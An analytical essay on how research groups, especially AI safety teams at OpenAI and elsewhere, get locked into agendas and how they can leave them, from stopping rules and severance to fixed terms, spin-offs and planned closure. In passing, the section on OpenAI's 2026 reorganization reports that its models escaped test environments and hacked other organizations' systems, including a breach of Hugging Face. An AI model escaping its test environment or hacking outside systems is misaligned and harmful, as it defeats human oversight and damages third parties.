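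In June 2024 Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy, and they announced that a safe superintelligence would be their one goal and one product. The company has no other products that need its chips, so it avoids the problem Superalignment had. It could still change its methods completely while keeping its goal, so it isn't necessarily a single-agenda organization. It has published so little research that outsiders can't tell whether its methods have changed.

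### Readiness, mission and preparedness

OpenAI closed another team, AGI Readiness, in October 2024. The team had advised OpenAI on how prepared the company and the world were for AGI. Its head, Miles Brundage, left to do policy research outside the industry and said that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready for AGI. Quartz reported that the team's economics sub-team would move under OpenAI's new chief economist and that other members would join other teams. OpenAI told CNBC that it fully supported Brundage's decision and would learn from his work.

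A colleague who had worked closely with Brundage left soon afterwards and gave the closure as one of her reasons. Her work had included digital sentience, a subject that doesn't obviously fit in a product company. The economists already had an executive whose job matched their work, so reassignment probably disrupted them much less.

Altman created the Mission Alignment team in September 2024 under Joshua Achiam. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, the company broke it up in early 2026, moved its seven employees to other teams and made Achiam "chief futurist". Achiam wrote that he would study how the world will change in response to AI. Platformer says the team existed to promote OpenAI's mission, and Ftrain quotes an opening to TechCrunch's report, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, that describes its purpose as communicating that mission to the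 public and to employees. Closing the team therefore probably ended no technical agenda. The team is easily mistaken for a second Superalignment, however. A copy of the TechCrunch report explains its work by quoting OpenAI's alignment research blog, and Gizmodo later described it as apparently the successor to Superalignment.

The changes of July 2026 affected far more research. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, put OpenAI's safety teams under Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice-president of research and safety. In a memo seen by WIRED, he explained that OpenAI was training models much faster and had shortened its release cycles. This was the second such merger in less than two years, according to Stan's *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (2026). Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left and was temporarily replaced by Saachi Jain. Achiam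 resigned the same week. A month later, Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) cited a WIRED report that the teams overseeing alignment were in a "messy reorganization". OpenAI's models had recently escaped their test environments and hacked other organizations' systems.

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models could cause catastrophes, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. According to the newsletter Obsolete, the team's head stepped down in 2025, when OpenAI consolidated safety governance under an internal advisory group. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team and divided its work among senior staff in existing teams. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," OpenAI replied, adding that the research leaders for each area all reported to Jain. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness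 team*, points out that the two sides agree about the division of work, and nobody seems to have lost a job. They disagree about whether specialists in separate groups with the same boss are still a team. The company may have lost little if Jain compares risks across the areas herself, but if she has no time for that, both groups could miss a risk that combines biology and hacking.

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, rather than reassigning them, over an alleged mishandling of sensitive information. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they deny leaking to the press and say they followed the company's norms at the time. Korbak and Balesni had worked on whether people can catch a model misbehaving by reading its written reasoning. Balesni was seeking commitments between companies to keep that reasoning readable. Korbak was the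 technical contact for the evaluation group METR during an investigation of OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models.

Such work depends on trust between particular people at different organizations, which a company can't transfer by reorganizing. The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR, but they did not accuse the company of firing them to stop their research.

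### When changing is too easy

OpenAI could close Superalignment cheaply because the staff had general skills and used the same chips and software as everybody else. The rule for changing agenda favours low switching costs, but it assumes that the people deciding want what is best for the mission. Lock-in occurs when they count private losses from a change. Executives may instead count a gain that has nothing to do with the mission, such as freeing chips for a product. Writing G for that gain, they will drop an agenda they should have kept when

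S − G < N − O < S.

Suppose the old agenda is worth 10 units to the mission, the new one is worth 11, and switching loses 2. Switching would leave the mission with 9, so the company should keep the old agenda. If executives also count a gain of 3 from other priorities, they value switching at 12 and do it, and the mission loses 1 unit. If the team had been made up of narrow specialists with tools nobody else could use, switching might have lost 8 units instead of 2. The executives would then have valued it at 6 and left the team alone. Specialization can therefore protect an agenda from executives with other priorities, but it also increases the loss from every worthwhile change.

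G's size in 2024 is hard to estimate. Tech Brew summarizes a New Yorker investigation arguing that OpenAI systematically abandoned its founding commitment to safety. The investigation relied partly on memos by Sutskever and notes by Dario Amodei, who both now run rival companies. The refusals to provide computing power seem better evidence. They began well before anyone could fairly judge a four-year research plan, so disappointing results are unlikely to explain them. Executives may still have sincerely believed that testing current models was a better use of the chips.

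They may also have underestimated S. A company can reassign 25 people in an afternoon, but those people can quit. If Kokotajlo's figures are right, OpenAI lost nearly half of its AGI safety staff in a few months. The wider field lost less, since several of those who left continued similar work at Anthropic.

### Whether spreading people out gives them more influence

OpenAI, Google and Meta have all defended breaking up safety teams by arguing that the work belongs throughout the company. A safety researcher who works alongside the people training a model can notice a problem months before launch and fix it with a small change, while a separate team may not learn of it until the only remedy is a delay that executives don't want. Axios reported in 2024 that critics consider a dedicated team the best way to secure resources and a say in decisions.

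Superalignment is an awkward example for those critics because it was a dedicated team, led by a co-founder and publicly promised resources, and it still couldn't get the chips. A separate team evidently also needs some control over its budget.

The case for integration is also much stronger for work on models about to launch than for research on systems that don't exist yet. A researcher who makes next month's model harder to misuse will find willing colleagues in a product team. Research on future systems has no launch to improve, and may need several people working together. As in the Conjecture example, spreading people too thinly could leave every project short of staff, unless the product teams' managers lend researchers to one another.

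People with integrated jobs can also be dissatisfied with their influence. David Robinson, who says he led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, resigned in October 2026 and called the company's culture "broken". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that fixing problems after they appear "guarantees periodic failures". OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures. This is one person's account, and colleagues who are content with their influence have less reason to write about it.

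Better evidence would come from following the reassigned staff. If most of them still spent their time on safety a year later, and their objections changed or delayed launches more often than before, integration would have increased their influence. Some of those objections would have to cost the company money, since a product team will accept cheap fixes from anybody. For long-term research, the best measure would be its share of computing power each quarter before and after a merger. Even these measures would be hard to interpret, because OpenAI's models and release schedule were changing at the same time as its teams. To isolate the effect of integration, a company could integrate half of its safety groups a year before the rest and compare the two halves during that year.

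## Ways to make an agenda cheaper to leave, and what they cost

A research group can lower its switching cost years before it wants to change agenda, starting with the people it hires. In the skill-weights example, an interpretability specialist produces 1.8 units more than a generalist if the agenda lasts and 1.2 less if it changes. If q is now the chance of a change, she is the better hire when

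1.8(1 − q) > 1.2q,

which means when q is below 60%. If a change also costs the laboratory 1 unit per specialist in retraining or severance, her disadvantage rises to 2.2 and the threshold falls to 45%.

This assumes that both people cost the same to employ, that their skills stay fixed, that the generalist needs no retraining, and that the agenda either lasts for the whole job or changes as soon as it begins. The last assumption matters most. If the figures are yearly and the agenda changes halfway through a four-year job, the specialist gains 3.6 units on the generalist before the change and loses 2.4 after it. Subtracting 1 unit for retraining her still leaves her 0.2 ahead. Redwood's lesson, to settle on a direction before hiring many people, is a way to avoid early changes.

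Hiring can also alter q. A director who expects no change will hire specialists, who may then make her forecast come true by resisting a change that the laboratory ought to make. Generalists provide some insurance, but if q is really 20%, each one is worth an average of 1 unit less to the laboratory than a specialist, even allowing for the specialist's retraining.

### Putting an end date on the organization or the manager

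A group that closes when its agenda ends never has to find its specialists other work. A focused research organization (FRO) is a nonprofit start-up that builds a tool or dataset for other scientists within a limited time. Marblestone and Gamick write in *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward* that when they began launching FROs through their nonprofit, Convergent Research, they looked for projects that needed 10 to 30 full-time staff, $20–50 million and three to seven years. One FRO, E11 Bio, aims to make mapping the brain's wiring a hundred times cheaper. Convergent urges each FRO to plan from the start where its tools will go afterwards, such as to a company, a foundation or a government body.

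Under the hiring rule, an FRO can safely choose specialists, because their jobs end with the agenda and nobody has a permanent position to defend. The specialists bear more of the risk, and some will probably leave in the last year, when the group needs them to finish and document their work. Marblestone and Gamick say that recruiting has been easier than people feared, though FROs struggle to compete with large technology companies for some senior staff.

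That is the founders' own account, and after four years the first FROs were only beginning to reach their transitions. The format also needs a product that people can describe in advance, such as a cheaper brain map, so it probably doesn't suit work on a theory of why models deceive people. Some AI safety projects may fit. Convergent has helped the UK research agency ARIA develop ideas for new FROs, including one for hardware to help govern AI.

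The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) limits how long the people who choose its agendas can stay. It has about 100 program managers, who each identify a technical problem, pay outside teams to work on it, and leave after three to five years. *A Case Study on DARPA* (Yerger, 2024) reports that about a quarter of them leave each year. A manager who will leave soon has little reason to make herself hard to replace. DARPA also has no laboratories of its own, so when a program ends, its contractors have to deal with any idle researchers.

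The turnover has drawbacks. New managers revisit ideas that failed before, which is useful only if the technology has improved, and the people who could tell them whether it has may have left. Pay is another problem. Yerger cites an estimate that experienced engineers at large technology companies earn at least twice as much as DARPA's managers, compared with about 20% more in the 1960s. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) adds that short terms weaken accountability, since a program's failure need not affect its manager's next job. At ARPA-E, the energy department's version of DARPA, designing a program can take half of a three-year term.

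DARPA's reputation rests on a few spectacular successes, including the forerunner of the internet, but nobody has shown that limited terms caused them. Limited terms also don't guarantee that bad programs end. Project AGILE, a covert effort to support combat operations in Vietnam, was "an unmitigated disaster" by Yerger's account, but because it was secret, it escaped scrutiny and lasted more than a decade.

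### Janelia's fifteen-year plan

The Janelia Research Campus, a biology institute near Washington, gave whole research areas an end date. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private nonprofit, pays for nearly all of Janelia's work. In *Looking back and looking forward at Janelia* (2019), Rubin and O'Shea explained that the institute drifted slowly towards maintaining its successful programs unless managers resisted. They also thought nobody could tell, at the time, that Janelia's involvement in a subject had stopped being worthwhile.

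Janelia chose a fixed term of 15 years for each research area. By then, universities could carry on an area that had succeeded, and Janelia should perhaps give up on one that was still stuck. A new area would start every five years, and departing scientists would get generous funding to take with them. Janelia exempted its tool-building and computation groups from the schedule because they serve every area, so it would not have to rebuild its tools when it changed subjects.

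Janelia abandoned the schedule during its first term. In June 2026 it decided to close both of its current areas early, one begun in 2019 and the other in 2022, according to *Janelia sunsets rodent work, launches transparent fish project* (McMurray, 2026). It wanted to make room for imaging the entire brain of *Danionella*, a tiny fish that stays transparent as an adult. This is quite a gamble, because the species that neuroscientists favour wasn't officially identified until 2021, according to WNYC's *Is a transparent fish the future of brain science?*

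Six to eight Janelia laboratories that study rodents have about three years, and an extra $1 million each, to finish their projects and find new homes. Janelia offered some other laboratories the chance to redirect their work. Gerald Rubin, who helped design the 15-year terms, said that the scientists were first-rate but that their research would have happened elsewhere without Janelia. An institute locked in to its agenda can't give up good work for that reason.

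But in return for stability, the scientists had accepted renewable five-year contracts under which they couldn't earn tenure or apply for outside grants. One told McMurray that four or five years was enough to set up an experiment but not to turn it into papers that other employers would recognize. Another said, "I cannot trust HHMI anymore." The $1 million can pay for equipment and staff in a new laboratory, but it can't make up for the missing papers. Janelia's next recruits may also put less faith in a promise of 15 years.

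If leaders can change the end date, staff have little security, and donors have little reason to expect the work to stop on time. Someone else would have to control the date to reassure both groups. For instance, a donor could commit the whole sum at the start and rule out any extension.

### Keeping an alternative alive

An organization can also explore a second agenda before it is ready to leave the first. The management scholars Charles O'Reilly and Michael Tushman call a firm ambidextrous if it can run its existing business while developing a very different one. They recommend giving the new work its own unit, with its own staff and habits, under senior executives who oversee both. The contact lens maker Ciba Vision did this for several new products in the 1990s and paid for them by cancelling dozens of smaller projects on conventional lenses.

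In 2004 O'Reilly and Tushman reported on 35 attempts at breakthrough innovation. Some firms used an ambidextrous structure, in which a separate unit runs the new project but reports to the firm's existing senior management. More than 90% of these attempts succeeded, compared with about a quarter of those run within existing departments. However, the firms chose their own structures, and executives probably give separate units to the projects they believe in most. A 2013 meta-analysis by Paulina Junni and colleagues also found that ambidextrous firms tended to perform better, but the strength of the relationship depended on the setting and on the measures researchers used.

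For a laboratory, the main benefit is practice with a rival method. Two researchers who have spent six months on it know what it yields after the slow start and can teach it to everyone else. Faster learning shortens the time the new method needs to catch up, as in the competency-trap example. But the laboratory loses most of the work those two would have done on the main agenda, and in a group of ten they are a fifth of the staff. They also may not stay independent for long if they share an office with the other eight.

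### Deciding in advance when to stop

A stopping rule specifies which result, by which date, would end a project. People write it before they have invested much in the project, so it should help against the inflated estimates that Arkes and Blumer found. In Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw's 1992 experiment on investment decisions, participants who set minimum targets in advance committed less money to a failing course of action.

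For example, a laboratory developing a lie detector might agree to stop if, after nine months, the detector catches no more planted lies than a linear probe. Google DeepMind sets a much shorter limit of two weeks for exploratory work. ARC's condition is looser. It expects to stay with theoretical problems until it becomes "more pessimistic about tractability" or grows enough to branch out. This gives a reason to stop but no date or test, so ARC's researchers would still have to decide how pessimistic they need to be.

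Very precise rules can fail too. Many FROs began with numerical milestones modelled on DARPA's contracts, but Marblestone and Gamick found that people could rarely predict the right ones years ahead. FROs now revise their near-term goals several times a year and keep go/no-go decisions for points that test whether the whole project makes sense. This seems wise, but it also lets a team change any goal it is about to miss. Convergent makes that harder by sitting on the FROs' boards and holding teams to their most important milestones.

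Funders sometimes enforce such rules. *Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) studied how ARPA-E manages its projects and found that those that missed major milestones were far more likely to lose their funding altogether. Even with milestones, though, ARPA-E expanded budgets and timetables more often than it cut them.

Outside reviewers can check whether a group has met its own standard, although they know less than the staff and tend to score novel ideas lower. ARPA-E asks reviewers for advice on which projects to fund but doesn't let them decide. About half of the projects it funded from 2009 to 2015 would not have been chosen on review scores alone. Its directors tended to choose proposals that reviewers disagreed about, and Goldstein and Kearney found that this caused no significant loss of short-term performance.

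A safety group could copy this by asking three outsiders for written criticism and paying most attention to where they disagree. But ARPA-E's directors choose among other people's projects, while a founder may be judging her own. In that case the reviews should also go to the board, because otherwise she can quietly ignore them. Reviews also take up staff time, and in a field as small as alignment, a qualified reviewer is often a friend or a competitor.

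### Paying people to accept a change

Retraining and severance guarantees reduce the private loss P, which can let a locked-in laboratory change agendas if they take little away from the mission. Putting these guarantees in the employment contract would settle the terms before anyone had an agenda to protect. Retraining keeps people who know how the organization works, so it is usually the better choice when they could learn the new methods in a few months. Severance makes more sense when the new agenda needs different people.

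But a generous guarantee can make staff more specialized. In the earlier table on how narrow to become, a researcher who gives the agenda an 80% chance of lasting produces 8.7 units if it lasts and 5.9 if it doesn't. If the laboratory promises to make up the whole difference, her best choice is to learn as though the agenda were certain to last. She then produces 9.5 units if it lasts and 5.3 if it doesn't, so the laboratory owes her 4.2 units in compensation if the agenda changes, instead of 2.8.

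A flat payment, such as six months' salary, avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how specialized a researcher has become. It won't fully compensate the most specialized people, who are most likely to resist a change. It may also overpay generalists, who could then favour a change for the money.

### Spin-offs and planned closure

A group with two agendas can split instead of choosing between them. The Alignment Research Center once housed ARC Evals, now called METR, a project that evaluated AI models for dangerous capabilities. Beth Barnes ran it with a small team that worked largely apart from the rest of the centre, according to an early version of METR's website. The team announced in September 2023 that it would leave. That December it completed what METR calls its "incubation period" and became a separate nonprofit under its present name.

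ARC's theory and evaluations teams already worked separately before the spin-off, so neither had to adopt the other's methods. Other spin-offs are harder to arrange. When Ought's staff moved to Elicit, for instance, Ought needed an independent valuation of the software it was selling. After a spin-off, each organization needs its own board, accounts and donors. The parent organization also becomes narrower. Without the evaluations team, ARC is closer to being a single-agenda organization, and a theorist who loses faith in the agenda can no longer switch to evaluations without changing employers.

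If no part of the work is worth continuing, the organization can close. *The Planned Close of an NGO* describes a human rights group that deliberately shut down after eight years, and suggests that such "time-bound" organizations may be a new form. Other charities have decided to close only later, while they still had money. *Why One Charity Chose to Wind Down While Still Flush With Cash*, in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, reports that the head of Full Frame considered letting it collapse suddenly, struggling on with fewer staff, merging, or closing in an orderly way. She chose to close in an orderly way, which meant publishing the charity's research and leaving its mission to volunteers.

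Closing early lets an organization take better care of its staff and its work. Nonprofit Quarterly's *How Dissolving Your Nonprofit Can Strengthen the Sector* describes an advocacy group called TOA that gave its staff severance, helped them look for jobs where it could, and passed its reports and website to groups that could use them. A safety group could do the same with its code and its records of failed experiments. But it would have to decide to close while another grant may still seem possible. If it spends $200,000 a month and wants three months to finish its work, plus the equivalent of three months' spending for severance, it must make that decision with $1.2 million in the bank.

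None of these charities was a research laboratory, and most closed partly because of money. Candid reports that GlobalWA, an association of international development groups, closed after several attempts to raise more money. Closing a group because its idea has stopped working is probably harder when donors still like the group.

### What easy exit can destroy

The main objection to all these mechanisms is that people won't spend years learning a difficult method if their employer might drop it at the next review. Delfgaauw and Swank defended some inertia for this reason. A group that is too easy to redirect might never become very good at anything.

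Frequent reviews can also end slow programs that would have succeeded. Suppose a good program needs four years to produce its main result, and each review has a 15% chance of stopping it by mistake and a 50% chance of stopping a bad program.

| Reviews before the result | Good programs that survive | Bad programs that survive |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (yearly) | 61% | 12.5% |
| 7 (every six months) | 32% | 0.8% |

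Moving from yearly to half-yearly reviews ends nearly all the remaining bad programs, but it also ends almost half of the good ones that would have survived yearly reviews. The calculation assumes that each review's mistakes are independent. If the same sceptic runs every review, a good program that survives the first will probably survive the rest.

DARPA's history offers some support for the objection. J. C. R. Licklider's program there in the 1960s helped create personal computing and the internet, and Yerger notes that it had no specific goals or roadmap. He also reports that over 70% of the agency's most disruptive successes came before 1972, when oversight was lighter, but warns that the Cold War or something else about the period could explain this.

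A defender of easy exit could reply that short commitments can add up to long ones. Bonvillian and Van Atta, cited in *The DARPA Model for Transformative Technologies*, point out that DARPA has "multigenerational programs", in which a promising short program leads to another. The work continues as long as its results justify a new commitment. This requires early results to be informative, and they often aren't when a method starts slowly.

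I find a comparison of medical researchers more persuasive, because it separates a scientist's security from her project's.

HHMI funds selected scientists and lets them change direction, while the NIH usually funds projects with aims fixed in advance. Azoulay and two colleagues found in 2011 that HHMI's scientists published more high-impact papers than similarly qualified scientists with NIH grants. A safety group could promise its researchers several years of employment without promising that the agenda will last. If the agenda ended, their narrowest skills might still lose value, but they would keep their income, so they would have less reason to defend a failing project.

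The objection is strongest when a method takes years to learn and early results are a poor guide to later ones. Azoulay and colleagues think that DARPA's approach needs goals with measurable progress, and that it may not suit a goal like "revolutionizing our understanding of the human brain". The same probably applies to fully reverse-engineering neural networks and to much of ARC's theoretical work. The reply is stronger for work such as building probes or testing models' behaviour, where a researcher can learn the methods in months and new models may soon make old results obsolete.

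### Matching the remedy to the cause

These mechanisms address different causes of lock-in, and some of them make little sense for a small group.

| Mechanism | Main cause it addresses | Group of ten | Large company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring generalists | Narrow skills | Suitable | Suitable, but less necessary |
| Fixed-term organization | Staff dependence | Suitable if donors fund the full term | Rarely suitable |
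| Limited terms for managers | Leaders' dependence | Difficult if the founder leads | Suitable |
| End dates for research areas | Staff dependence | Much the same as closing | Suitable |
| Separate exploratory unit | Narrow skills and lack of practice | One or two people at most | Suitable |
| Stopping rules and outside reviewers | Inflated estimates | Suitable | Suitable if executives follow them |
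| Retraining or severance guarantee | Staff dependence; retraining also helps with skills | Suitable with reserves | Suitable |
| Spin-off | Conflict between two agendas | Only if both halves can survive | Possible |
| Planned closure | Staff dependence | Suitable | Applies to teams, not the company |

Few of these measures do much to reduce lock-in from tools. Janelia's permanent tool-building groups come closest, because they can serve a new research area as well as an old one. A group of ten is too small for a separate tools team, but it can use public software where possible and keep its own code general. Focused research organizations (FROs) and well-managed closures leave behind tools that help other groups more than the organization that built them.

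A small group should probably start with a stopping rule and a flat severance payment, because it can write both into its plans before it hires anyone. The severance requires a reserve, which the group could ask its first donor to fund. The group could also add an outside reviewer who reports to the board, particularly if the founder's reputation depends on the agenda.

A large company can usually offer displaced researchers another job, so it has less need of severance and more room for separate units. But it should first find out whether its agendas are too hard to leave or too easy. OpenAI's executives could already close Superalignment with little consequence for themselves. A stopping rule would have helped that team only if it had also prevented the executives from cutting off the team's computing power before the agreed date.
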